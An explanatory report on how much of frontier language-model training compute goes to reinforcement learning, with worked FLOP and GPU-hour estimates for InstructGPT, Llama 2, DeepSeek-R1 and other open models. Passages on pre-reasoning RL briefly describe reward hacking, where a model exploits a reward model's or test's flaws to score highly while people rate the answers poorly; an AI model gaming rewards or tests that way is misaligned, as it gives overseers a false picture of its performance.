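# The Share of Reinforcement Learning in Frontier AI Training Compute, 2024 to 2026

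## Training stages and how their compute is measured

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are adjusted during training. Developers train these models in stages. During pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. During reinforcement learning (RL), a later stage, the model attempts tasks, and a training algorithm adjusts its weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Until late 2024, all training after pretraining used roughly 1% as much compute as pretraining. By 2026, some developers said that their training after pretraining used more compute than pretraining itself.

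Compute here means the number of arithmetic operations, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Totals are in scientific notation, so 3e24 is a 3 followed by 24 zeros. RL's share of the total depends a good deal on what is counted and in which unit. All the calculations below use a hypothetical model with 50 billion parameters, pretrained on 10 trillion tokens.

### From raw text to a reasoning model

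Pretraining uses web pages, books, code and scientific writing. The model predicts the next token at each position, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The result is a base model, which encodes a great deal of knowledge and can continue almost any text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions.

Mid-training, which some authors call continued pretraining, uses the same training objective as pretraining but on a narrower range of data, typically mathematics, code and worked solutions. It gives the model more of the skills that RL can then strengthen. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) describes it as a bridge between broad pretraining data and the tasks used in RL. In the paper's experiments on very small models, mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8%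 on the hardest problems, at equal compute.

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects prompts with good responses written by people or other models, and the model learns to predict those responses token by token. For a reasoning model, many of these responses are long worked solutions. After SFT, the model answers prompts in roughly the format the developer wants.

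Preference training targets qualities that no program can check, such as tone or tact, and changes how the model responds more than it changes the model's skills. People compare pairs of answers. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer trains a separate reward model to predict their choices, then uses RL to train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

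The next stage is RL on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known results or programming tasks with tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the compute behind AI models, calls this stage reasoning training. The developer supplies the problems and a checker. *NgramRL* (2026) describes three parts to each step of GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used algorithm. First, the model generates a group of attempts, or rollouts, at each problem. A reward model or a checking program then scores them, and an update raises the probability of the attempts that scored above their group's average. After many such steps, the model reasons at length before it answers.

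In practice, developers blend and repeat these stages. *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection Team, 2026) lists two rounds of mid-training for the open model Beam, then SFT, large-scale RL, a separate alignment stage and finally a merge of several specialised models into one.

### Counting the operations

For every stage in which a model learns from existing text, one rule does nearly all the work:

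training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains the factor of 6. Running a token forward through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change, takes about four, for a total of about six. For the invented model, pretraining takes 6 × 5e10 × 1e13 = 3e24 FLOP.

Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their sub-networks. For these models, the parameter count used in the rule includes only the active parameters, those that process a given token. A model with 500 billion parameters, of which 50 billion are active, would take as much compute to pretrain as the earlier hypothetical model.

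RL takes more compute per token because the model processes each rollout at least twice. Fast generation software first produces the rollout, using 2 operations per parameter for each token. Separate training software then runs a forward and a backward pass over the finished text, using another 6. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) and *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) independently count the same total of 8 operations per parameter per token. If the hypothetical model generates 1.5 trillion tokens during RL and trains on all of them, generation takes 1.5e23 FLOP and the updates take 4.5e23, for a total of 6e23.

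Many recipes also run a reference model, a frozen copy from before RL, to keep the trained model from drifting too far. This adds 2 FLOP per parameter and token, bringing the total to 10 by the accounting in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026). If the software also runs a separate pass to recompute the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens when it wrote them, the total rises to 12, according to *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026). For the invented model, these variants require 7.5e23 and 9e23 FLOP, respectively.

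A learned reward model adds 2 operations per parameter for each token it reads. One with 10 billion parameters that read every rollout would add 3e22 FLOP here, about 5%. The addition can be much larger when the reward model is large relative to the model being trained. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model under several kinds of reward. Weight updates took about 72% of RL compute in the best runs with rule-based rewards, which need almost no compute, and about 44% when a 7-billion-parameter model scored the reasoning.

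Adjustments also go the other way, because a developer need not train on everything the model generates. If all attempts at a problem receive the same score, GRPO has nothing to compare, and the usual practice is to drop the group. So the safer formula keeps two token counts apart, as *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) does:

RL FLOP ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens generated + 6 × parameters × tokens trained on

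RL can process far more tokens during generation than it uses in updates. In the agent training that *Divergent Paths* (2026) describes, generation made up 89% of the FLOP, which implies that only about one token in 24 reached an update. The generation tokens include text the model read as well as text it wrote. If the invented developer dropped half the tokens before the update, RL would use 3.75e23 FLOP instead of 6e23.

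The same 1.5 trillion generated tokens can thus require anywhere from 3.75e23 to 9e23 FLOP, a factor of 2.4, depending on the training recipe. An outsider who knows the token count but not the recipe can't narrow that range. The formulas also omit attention compute, which grows with the length of the text because the model relates each token to all the earlier ones. Reasoning traces can run to tens of thousands of tokens, so the omission probably understates RL compute somewhat more than pretraining compute.

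### Ratio and share

Two figures describe how RL compares with pretraining. The ratio r is RL compute divided by pretraining compute. The share s is RL compute divided by all the compute of the final training run. If pretraining and RL are the only stages large enough to matter,

s = r / (1 + r)

A ratio of 0.01 gives a share of 1%, a ratio of 0.2 gives 17%, and a ratio of 1, which is parity, gives 50%. The two figures are nearly equal when RL is small, but confusing them near parity causes large errors. For example, a developer who says its RL compute "equals 50%" may mean half of pretraining compute, which is a share of 33%, or half of the total.

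The invented model has r = 6e23 / 3e24 = 0.2. Its smaller stages barely disturb the result:

| Stage | Tokens | FLOP per parameter and token | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 10 trillion | 6 | 3e24 |
| Mid-training | 500 billion | 6 | 1.5e23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 10 billion | 6 | 3e21 |
| Preference training (RLHF) | 10 billion | 8 | 4e21 |
| RL on checkable tasks | 1.5 trillion | 8 | 6e23 |

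Including every row in the total lowers the last row's share from 17% to 16%. The choice of RL recipe has a larger effect. The simple formula gives a share of 11% at 3.75e23 FLOP and 23% at 9e23 FLOP.

### From chip time to FLOP

Often nobody outside the developer knows the tokens, but there is some information about the hardware. A GPU-hour is one AI chip occupied for one hour, whatever it achieves in that time. The conversion is

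FLOP = GPU-hours × 3,600 × peak rate × utilization

where the peak rate is the number of operations per second that the chip could do at best, and utilization is the fraction of that peak which the training achieves. For Nvidia's H100 the peak is 989e12 operations per second in the common 16-bit number format, the figure that *Deep Ignorance* (2025) uses, and about twice that in 8-bit. A careless choice of format can therefore double an estimate.

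Utilization is often an assumed figure, so Epoch AI prefers to count operations where it can. Epoch AI puts utilization at 30–50% for large training runs, and *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites 38–43% for the pretraining of Meta's Llama 3.1 on H100s. At 40% utilization and a peak rate of 1e15 FLOP per second per GPU, the hypothetical pretraining run of 3e24 FLOP takes about 2.1 million GPU-hours.

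The same 40% would be badly wrong for RL, because a model generates text one token at a time and must fetch all its weights from memory again for each token. During pretraining the text already exists, so the chip can work on thousands of tokens each time it fetches a weight. *EfficientRollout* (2026) uses the standard approximation that a generation step takes as long as moving the data or doing the arithmetic, whichever is slower.

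At two bytes per parameter, the invented model's weights occupy 1e11 bytes. A chip with a memory bandwidth of 3e12 bytes per second needs about 33 milliseconds to read them, but only about 0.1 milliseconds to do the 1e11 operations for one token. A chip generating a single answer therefore does useful arithmetic about 0.3% of the time. (In practice the weights would be split across several chips, but the proportion would be the same.) Generating 32 answers in parallel uses each read of the weights for 32 tokens, which raises the figure to about 10%. Larger batches raise it further, though the chip must also read each answer's own store of intermediate results, which grows as the answer gets longer.

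Measured utilization is similarly low. *An Efficient vLLM-Based Inference Pipeline for Unified Audio Understanding and Generation* (2026) reports the utilization of an H100 running audio-language models. For one model, utilization rose from 0.1% when answers were generated one at a time to just under 10% with good batching. A smaller model reached only 3.3%.

RL's second problem is that chips spend time waiting. In the simplest arrangement, all chips must finish their rollouts before the update begins, and answer lengths vary widely. In *RollPacker*'s (2025) runs, three quarters of the answers ended within about 1,100 tokens, while the longest ran to 16,000. In a more extreme case from *BatchGen* (2026), the last eight or fewer of 256 answers accounted for 30–80% of generation time. As answers finish, batches shrink and then chips go idle. *TIDE* (Jacob, Borjigin-Wang et al., 2026) found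 that up to 30% of total run time was lost to idle chips and up to another 10% to shrunken batches, so ordinary systems reached 57–83% of the best achievable throughput. Developers can shorten the wait by training on rollouts from slightly older weights, but this does not reduce the memory traffic.

Together these effects mean that generation takes most of RL's training time, even though it accounts for the smaller part of the arithmetic. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) reports that generation takes 70–80% of total training time in typical tasks, and *EfficientRollout* reports nearly 70%. If generation accounts for 2 of every 8 operations and takes three quarters of the time, it runs at about a ninth of the speed of the updates. If the updates run at 40% utilization, generation then runs at 4 or 5%, including idle time. This figure is only inferred,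 from academic set-ups much smaller than a frontier developer's, but it is consistent with the direct measurements.

### Three units, three shares

At 5% utilization, generating the hypothetical model's RL samples takes about 830,000 GPU-hours for 1.5e23 FLOP. The updates use three times as many FLOP (4.5e23) but take only about 310,000 GPU-hours because they run at 40% utilization. In total, RL takes 1.15 million GPU-hours and pretraining takes 2.08 million. The ratio of RL to pretraining is therefore 0.55 in GPU-hours, compared with 0.2 in FLOP.

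Dollars follow GPU-hours as long as every hour costs the same. Epoch AI takes $2 per GPU-hour as a typical cloud price, which makes pretraining cost $4.2 million and RL $2.3 million. But the price need not be uniform, since a developer can generate on one kind of chip and train on another, and RL on programming tasks also needs ordinary servers on which the model's code can run. Suppose those add $0.5 million:

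| Unit | Pretraining | RL | Ratio | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP | 3e24 | 6e23 | 0.20 | 17% |
| GPU-hours | 2.08 million | 1.15 million | 0.55 | 35% |
| Dollars | $4.2 million | $2.8 million | 0.67 | 40% |

All three rows describe the same training run. This developer's RL would take as many GPU-hours as pretraining if it used only about 0.36 times as many FLOP.

The right unit depends on the question. Shen and colleagues used FLOP to study how to divide a compute budget because clock time also depends on each stage's hardware and software. They acknowledged, however, that clock time better reflects the actual cost of a run. GPU-hours are probably the better unit for studying how a company uses its data centres.

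Converting RL hours to FLOP with the wrong utilization can produce a large error. The invented developer's RL stage has an overall utilization of about 15%, so using pretraining's 40% would give 1.65e24 FLOP, almost three times too many. Epoch AI has used 30% for such a conversion, with the warning that RL may differ. Reported utilization can also be incomplete. According to *Planner-R1* (2025), the figure from verl, a common software library for RL, covers only the weight updates and omits generation. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) notes that monitoring tools can show high activity while the processor is mostly waiting for memory, so high activity is weak evidence of high utilization.

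### The final run and the rest of the budget

The discussion so far concerns the final training run, which directly produced the released model. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains that compute figures for AI models commonly count the operations needed to train the final version. The developer's R&D compute is larger because it also includes small-scale trials, failed runs and models that were never released.

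The difference could be especially large for RL, because a developer may need many parallel experiments to learn which problems, reward models and settings work. Epoch AI warns that the whole cost of developing a reasoning model might far exceed the direct cost of its main run. Suppose the hypothetical developer used 1e25 FLOP on all R&D, of which the final run, at 3.76e24, was 38%. If half of the remaining compute went into RL experiments, RL's share of R&D compute would be 37%, and if a tenth did, it would be 12%. RL is 16% of the final run in both cases, so its share of a released model's training compute is very weak evidence of how the developer divides the rest of its compute.

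## Post-training's share before reasoning models

In January 2022, OpenAI introduced InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 that was better at following instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports the compute used to train InstructGPT and to pretrain GPT-3 in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 1e15 operations per second for a day, or 8.64e19 FLOP. Pretraining the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, while SFT took 4.9 and the version with RLHF took 60.

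RLHF therefore used 1.6% as much compute as pretraining, and SFT used 0.13%. Their total, 1.8%, is approximate because the SFT figure covers 16 passes over the human demonstrations, while the model from which RL started was trained for only two. OpenAI's public announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), put the total at less than 2% of pretraining's compute and data.

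### What the 60 units paid for

Most of the 60 petaflop/s-days probably did not go to RL. OpenAI ran 256,000 RL episodes, each with one prompt and one answer in a window of about 2,000 tokens. If every episode filled the window, RL processed about 5.2e8 tokens. At 8 operations per parameter per token, that comes to 8.5 petaflop/s-days.

The rest plausibly comes from ordinary pretraining text that OpenAI mixed into the RL stage. RL on human preferences had lowered the model's scores on some academic benchmarks, which OpenAI called an "alignment tax", and the added text was meant to counter this. OpenAI used eight times as many pretraining examples as RL episodes. If every example was full length and training took 6 operations per parameter per token, this text would account for another 51 petaflop/s-days, bringing the total to 59.5, almost exactly the published figure.

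If this reconstruction is right, about 85% of the compute in InstructGPT's RL stage went to next-token prediction on GPT-3's training data, and RL itself used about 0.2% as much compute as pretraining.

It also explains why another estimate for the same model is so much lower. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) puts InstructGPT's post-training at about 0.31% of pretraining compute (0.14% for SFT and 0.17% for RL). That estimate leaves out the pretraining text and counts an RL token as equal to a pretraining token. OpenAI's figure is better for the whole stage, but it's a poor measure of how much RL the model received.

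### A ceiling for Llama 2

Meta followed a similar recipe for the open model Llama 2. Its report, *Llama 2* (2023), has enough detail to set an upper limit on the compute used in most of the later stages. Meta pretrained the largest version, with 70 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens, which takes 8.4e23 FLOP by the counting rule. The run used 1,720,320 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100 chips. At the chip's peak rate of 312e12 operations per second, this implies a utilization of about 43%, so the token count and the hardware figures are consistent.

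The table uses generous assumptions for everything after pretraining. For SFT, it assumes each of Meta's 27,540 human-written examples fills the model's 4,096-token window and appears twice. Meta also trained two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. The table assumes each processed both answers in all 2.9 million available comparisons, at the average length of 596 tokens.

For RL, Meta and OpenAI both used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which normally trains a second network, the value model, to predict rewards. Meta ran 200 to 400 iterations with 512 answers in each. The table assumes 400 iterations with full windows. The 22 operations in the table are 8 for the language model, 2 for a frozen reference copy, 4 for the two reward models and 8 for a value model, all with 70 billion parameters.

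| Stage | Tokens | FLOP per parameter and token | FLOP | Relative to pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2 trillion | 6 | 8.4e23 | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 226 million | 6 | 9.5e19 | 0.01% |
| Two reward models | 7 billion | 6 | 2.9e21 | 0.35% |
| PPO | 839 million | 22 | 1.3e21 | 0.15% |

These later stages total about 0.5% of pretraining compute. The table counts one training run per model, but Meta retrained its reward models as new comparisons arrived and trained five successive RLHF versions.

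It also omits rejection sampling, which Meta used alone for the first four of those versions. The language model writes several answers to each prompt, a reward model picks the best, and the language model then trains on the chosen answers. Generating and scoring answers would reach 1% of pretraining compute at about 30 billion tokens, or 50 million answers of average length. With 100 answers per prompt, the largest number in Meta's charts, that would take half a million prompts. Meta could have done that over several rounds, so a total of 1% or 2% is possible. Reaching 10% this way would take about five million prompts, which seems very unlikely.

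The share in GPU-hours was probably higher than the share in FLOP, which was at most 0.15%. One PPO iteration took about 330 seconds, so 400 iterations took about 37 hours. If the run used 500 GPUs, a number chosen only for illustration, that would be about 18,000 GPU-hours, or 1.1% of pretraining. Meta's engineers had also found that their training software slowed generation by a factor of about 20 until they changed how it stored the model's weights.

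### The 100-to-1 rule

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) states that until recently, most language models used 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training, but it gives no source or calculation for this. It illustrates the ratio by supposing that GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train, but these are round numbers chosen for illustration and aren't evidence about GPT-4.5.

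The rule nevertheless fits the published accounts reasonably well. InstructGPT's ratio was about 60 to 1 with the pretraining text included. Llama 2's was about 200 to 1 without rejection sampling and its repeated training runs, and could have been near 100 to 1 with them.

Davidson and colleagues, one of whom worked at Epoch AI, surveyed techniques for improving a model after its initial training and found that fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of pretraining compute. The figure was about 0.1% for Toolformer, which learned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, and about 0.01% for WebGPT, which learned to browse the web.

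Their survey also has exceptions. The extra training for Minerva, Google's model for mathematics and science, used about 10% as much compute as its pretraining. But that training was next-token prediction on scientific text, which is closer to mid-training than to post-training as developers now use the terms. For Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the figure was about 2.5%. Neither model's extra training used RL.

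The 100 to 1 ratio is a good rule of thumb for the order of magnitude, but not a measured value for any particular model. InstructGPT, Llama 2 and the techniques in the survey all date from 2023 or before, and OpenAI never disclosed GPT-4's training compute. Post-training could therefore have grown to several percent of training compute at some companies by mid-2024 without appearing in these sources.

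### Why developers did not use more

Post-training's share was small partly because human-written data was scarce. For SFT to use 10% as much compute as Llama 2's pretraining, Meta would have needed about 24 million full-length examples, almost 900 times as many as it collected. Meta considered this unnecessary because tens of thousands of good examples already gave high-quality results. OpenAI had only about 13,000 prompts for SFT and made 16 passes over them, although the model's prediction error indicated overfitting after the first pass. Minerva and Orca avoided this limit because their training did not require people to write new examples.

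But a shortage of human writing can't directly limit RL, because the model generates its own answers. OpenAI's 256,000 episodes used about 31,000 different prompts, so the model answered each one about eight times. OpenAI could have kept generating and scoring answers for as long as it was willing to pay for the chips.

But more attempts helped only while the reward model's scores remained trustworthy, and those scores were noisy to begin with. In Ouyang and colleagues' tests, reward models predicted the choices of people outside their training group about 70% of the time, while the contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Meta's helpfulness model picked the answer people preferred in 63% of Meta's own test comparisons, and in only 55% of those where people saw little or no difference between the answers.

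If RL optimizes hard enough against such a scorer, the model can learn to exploit the scorer's mistakes, producing answers that the reward model scores highly but people rate poorly. Meta's researchers called this reward hacking. Both companies guarded against it by penalizing the model for moving too far from an earlier version. Meta also checked performance on held-out prompts to decide when to stop PPO.

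Besides stopping early, Meta could update the reward model. Its researchers warned that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly when the language model starts producing unfamiliar answers, so they collected new human comparisons before each round of training. Longer RL therefore still depended on human labour. With fresh comparisons, they saw no divergence between their own reward models and a more general one used as a check. Their experience supports treating reward hacking as a reason for caution, but it doesn't show how much more RL they could have done before the results got worse.

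The other common explanation is that post-training was meant to change a model's behaviour rather than add abilities. OpenAI described InstructGPT's training as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had. The results mostly fit this. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger, but Davidson and colleagues noted that InstructGPT improved little or not at all on many standard language benchmarks.

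*LIMA* (2023) supports the same view. The paper reported strong performance from a 65-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without RL. Teaching a model to answer in the right format and tone may therefore require little compute.

This explanation is partly circular, however. OpenAI argued that its training had a limited ability to teach new skills because it used so little compute and data, so the limited results can't fully explain the small budget. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI also argued that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on this kind of training was more cost-effective than training larger models.

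Unreliable learned rewards are probably the best explanation for the low RL share in particular. Buying more chips would not by itself have given developers a better judge of the answers. Developers could tolerate this because their aim was limited, and a small amount of RL was enough to make the models much more useful.

### The cost of human judgement

If human judgement was the scarce input, post-training probably made up a larger share of spending than of FLOP. The available evidence suggests this, though none of these sources gives a full budget. Meta described several months of work that required significant computing and annotation resources. Davidson and colleagues explicitly left human labour out of their estimates.

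The two measures can differ widely, as one case in their survey shows. Researchers trained a model to check mathematical solutions step by step, using 800,000 human labels. Davidson and colleagues estimated that the fine-tuning used about 0.001% as much compute as pretraining. At their figure of roughly $50 million for GPT-4's training compute, that share would cost about $500. At five seconds per label, the labelling would take about 1,100 hours and cost about $22,000 at an assumed wage of $20 an hour.

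A similar calculation for *Llama 2* gives a much larger sum. Meta collected 1.4 million comparisons of its own by having people write prompts and choose between two answers. At the same $20 an hour, this labour would cost about $470,000 if each comparison took one minute, or $2.4 million if each took five. Pretraining the 70-billion-parameter model would cost about $3.4 million at $2 per GPU-hour, so the comparisons alone would cost between 14% and 69% as much as pretraining. The later stages in the table used about 0.5% as much compute as pretraining.

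The time and wage are assumptions, and Meta could spread the cost of the comparisons over several model sizes. OpenAI's project seems to have been cheaper in relative terms. Ouyang and colleagues stated that data collection and all training runs, including experiments, cost a fraction of what OpenAI had spent on GPT-3, but they did not specify the fraction. None of these figures includes researchers' salaries. Post-training could therefore account for 1% of compute but a much larger share of spending.

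RL on checkable tasks loosened this constraint. A program can check each attempt without a new human label, and its standard doesn't shift as the model changes, although a model can still exploit a badly written test. Training compute rose only modestly at first. Epoch AI estimates that the early reasoning models that followed OpenAI's o1 in September 2024 most likely used less than 20% more training compute than their non-reasoning counterparts.

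## Open models whose RL compute can be counted

Outsiders do not know how much compute OpenAI spent on o1's RL. Four months after o1 appeared, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with similar benchmark scores, and published its weights and a description of its training. Evidence on RL compute is easiest to check for R1 and a few later open models, because their reports give batch sizes, step counts or chip-hours.

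### An estimate for DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek built R1 on the base model of DeepSeek-V3, a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active. Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens took 6 × 3.7e10 × 1.48e13 = 3.3e24 FLOP. It used about 2.66 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips.

The largest RL run turned the base model into an intermediate model, R1-Zero, without any SFT. DeepSeek's first report, in January 2025, gave neither the cost of this run nor the number of answers per step. Ege Erdil tried to fill the gap in Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*. His method was to count tokens:

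tokens = steps × questions per step × answers per question × tokens per answer

Erdil estimated from DeepSeek's charts that the RL run took about 8,000 steps, with an average of 4,000 tokens per answer. For the batch size, he used what he took to be the settings of an earlier DeepSeek project, 1,024 questions with 64 answers each. That gives 2.1 trillion tokens. At 8 FLOP per active parameter per token, the total is about 6e23 FLOP, nearly 20% of pretraining compute.

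Erdil's total of 8 operations is calculated differently from the usual 8. He counted 4 operations for generating a token instead of 2, because DeepSeek-V3's attention mechanism needs unusually many during generation. He then added 4 for the backward pass but left out the forward pass that precedes it. Including that pass would raise the total by a quarter.

Erdil said he was most uncertain about the batch size, but the alternative he mentioned, 512 questions per step, would only have halved the result. In a later article, Epoch AI used the 20% figure as a possible baseline for o1.

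### What DeepSeek disclosed

In September 2025 *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, which put the cost of training R1 at $294,000. This was the first cost figure DeepSeek had released for R1, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that the $294,000 is in addition to roughly $6 million for the base model.

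The revised report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), breaks the sum down at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour:

| Item | H800-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

R1-Zero occupied 512 chips for about 198 hours, which matches the table's first row. The table's total is 5.5% of V3's pretraining hours, or 5.3% of the 2.788 million GPU-hours that Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, gives for V3's training. So the disclosed ratio is about a quarter of Erdil's.

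The revised report also gives the missing batch size. Each step used 32 questions with 16 answers each, or 512 answers, where Erdil had assumed 65,536. Redoing his calculation with the published numbers, and keeping his answer length and his 8 operations, gives a very different result:

| Input | Erdil's estimate | With DeepSeek's published batch |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 8,000 | 10,400 |
| Questions per step | 1,024 | 32 |
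| Answers per question | 64 | 16 |
| Tokens per answer | 4,000 | 4,000 (Erdil's value) |
| Total tokens | 2.1 trillion | 21 billion |
| FLOP | 6e23 | 6.3e21 |
| Relative to pretraining | 19% | 0.2% |

The batch assumption was too high by a factor of 128, which the larger number of steps offset only slightly. The mistake may have come from the term "batch size", which DeepSeek's R1 report uses for the number of answers in a step. If the 1,024 in the earlier project also counted answers, Erdil should not have multiplied it by 64. Without that factor, his total would have been 33 billion tokens, fairly close to 21 billion.

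### Why the hours and the FLOP disagree

The batch size explains the gap in FLOP. However, R1's RL comes to about 5% of pretraining in chip time but 0.2% in FLOP. Most of that difference must come from the chips performing fewer FLOP per hour during RL than during pretraining.

V3's pretraining ran at about 3.4e14 FLOP per second per chip. If R1-Zero's run took 6.3e21 FLOP in 101,000 GPU-hours, it ran at 1.7e13, one twentieth of that rate. Erdil had calculated that RL would cost about as much as pretraining only if it ran at a fifth of pretraining's utilization. He thought utilization that low was unrealistic, so he converted his FLOP estimate to hours at roughly the pretraining rate and got 500,000 GPU-hours, or about $1 million. His FLOP estimate was about 100 times too high, but his estimate of the hours was only about 5 times too high, because overestimating the chips' speed offset much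 of the error.

The answer length is still uncertain. At step 8,200, DeepSeek raised the limit on an answer from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and the answers became much longer. Erdil's figure of 4,000 tokens is therefore probably too low for the whole run. An average of 10,000 tokens would give 1.6e22 FLOP, or 0.5% of pretraining, and the chips would have run at an eighth of their pretraining speed.

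R1-Zero could have generated at most 211 billion tokens, if every answer had run to the length limit. RL would then have taken 6.3e22 FLOP, or 1.9% of pretraining. Attention over such long answers could roughly double that compute, but the average answer was surely far shorter than the limit. Generating two trillion tokens was not possible on this hardware, since each chip would have had to generate and train on about 5,700 tokens per second for all 198 hours.

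DeepSeek states that R1-Zero's training made 1.6 passes over the data, which doesn't fit the report's other figures. At 32 questions per step, 10,400 steps use 332,800 questions, so 1.6 passes would imply about 208,000 distinct ones, but the report lists fewer than 90,000 reasoning problems. R1-Zero may have trained on more problems than the report lists, or one of the numbers may refer to something else. If the true number of questions was smaller, the FLOP count would be lower still, but the disclosed hours would not change.

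Reinforcement learning accounted for about 5% of chip time, and the best available estimate of its share of FLOP is 0.2–0.5%. The earlier estimate of 20% was reasonable given the information available in January 2025, but it is now obsolete.

### Which runs count as R1's training

These figures include R1-Zero, which is not an earlier version of R1 in the ordinary sense. R1's weights do not descend from R1-Zero's.

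DeepSeek used R1-Zero to generate reasoning examples, had people and another model clean them up, and fine-tuned the V3 base model on a few thousand of them. RL on that model then produced a stronger reasoner, which generated about 600,000 worked solutions. DeepSeek added 200,000 examples of other kinds and fine-tuned the original V3 base model on the combined set. A final RL stage of 1,700 steps produced R1.

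Only the last fine-tuning and the last RL stage changed the weights that DeepSeek released. If the RL stage also used 512 answers per step, and if answers averaged 8,000 tokens (Erdil's figure for the end of R1-Zero's training), it processed about 7 billion tokens. That is 2.1e21 FLOP, or 0.06% of pretraining. The fine-tuning used about as much compute. Its 805,000 examples average 5,355 tokens, so two or three passes take 1.9e21 to 2.9e21 FLOP.

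R1's RL ratio in FLOP is thus 0.06% on the narrowest reading of "final training run" and several times higher with R1-Zero included. The broader count seems more sensible, because R1 learned from solutions that an earlier run had to produce first. But this is a judgement, and the same choice affects the ratio for every developer that trains one model on the output of another. Even the broader count is incomplete, because DeepSeek first tried its methods on a 30-billion-parameter model, using older A100 chips, and its cost table leaves those experiments out.

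### Models that learned reasoning from a teacher

Nvidia and Microsoft each released a reasoning model in spring 2025. Both companies fine-tuned an existing model on reasoning generated by another developer's model, then applied RL.

Nvidia built Llama-Nemotron Ultra, which has 253 billion parameters, from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Nvidia removed or shrank parts of Meta's network to make it faster, then trained it on 153 billion more tokens to recover the lost quality. It then fine-tuned the model on worked solutions, many of them from DeepSeek-R1. Each step of the RL stage used 72 questions and 16 answers to each. The RL stage took about 140,000 H100-hours, according to *Llama-Nemotron* (2025).

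Epoch AI converted these hours to FLOP by assuming 30% utilization and a peak of 1e15 operations per second:

140,000 × 3,600 × 1e15 × 0.3 = 1.5e23 FLOP

Pretraining Llama 3.1 405B took about 4e25 FLOP, so the ratio is 0.4%. Comparing GPU-hours instead requires no assumption about utilization. Willison puts Meta's training run at 30.84 million GPU-hours, and 140,000 GPU-hours is 0.45% of that.

The two ratios agree largely because Epoch AI assumed a utilization for RL that is typical of pretraining. R1-Zero's case suggests that this is too high. At 15% utilization, the FLOP estimate would fall to 7.6e22, or 0.2%. Nvidia did speed up generation, which took most of each step's time. 8-bit arithmetic, together with the memory it saved, made generation 1.8 times as fast. The report's claim of over 90% GPU utilization comes from a passage about fitting the model into memory, so it should not go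 into the formula above as a share of peak arithmetic.

Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, with 14 billion parameters, used far less. Epoch AI took the number of steps and the batch from Microsoft's report:

90 steps × 64 problems × 8 attempts × 10,000 tokens = 460 million tokens

At 6 operations per parameter and token, this takes about 4e19 FLOP, which Epoch AI puts at under 0.01% of pretraining. Counting generation separately would raise the total to 5e19 FLOP. The answer length is the least certain input, because Epoch AI took it from the visual midpoint of a chart. Even if answers were three times as long, RL would still be at most a few hundredths of a percent of pretraining.

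### Why these models needed so little RL

A model that can already reason learns more from each RL attempt. Suppose a base model solves a hard problem 1% of the time. The chance that 16 attempts all fail is 85%, and GRPO then has no differences in reward to learn from. If fine-tuning first raises the success rate to 30%, that chance falls to about 0.3%. Erdil made the same point about strong base models, whose early rewards are less sparse.

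Nvidia also avoided wasting RL compute on easy questions. Before RL, it had a smaller model attempt each question eight times and discarded the questions that this model solved at least three quarters of the time.

Fine-tuning also transfers habits that RL otherwise develops by trial and error. DeepSeek tracked words that signal reflection, such as "mistake" and "verify", in R1-Zero's answers and found that their frequency rose five- to sevenfold over the run. The model almost never used "wait" to signal reflection early in training, and this use rose sharply only after step 8,000. A model fine-tuned on R1's solutions trains on such passages from the start, and each token of an example provides a training signal, whereas in RL an answer of several thousand tokens may receive a single score.

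The numbers of attempts differ accordingly. R1-Zero made about 5.3 million during training. Phi-4-reasoning made 46,080.

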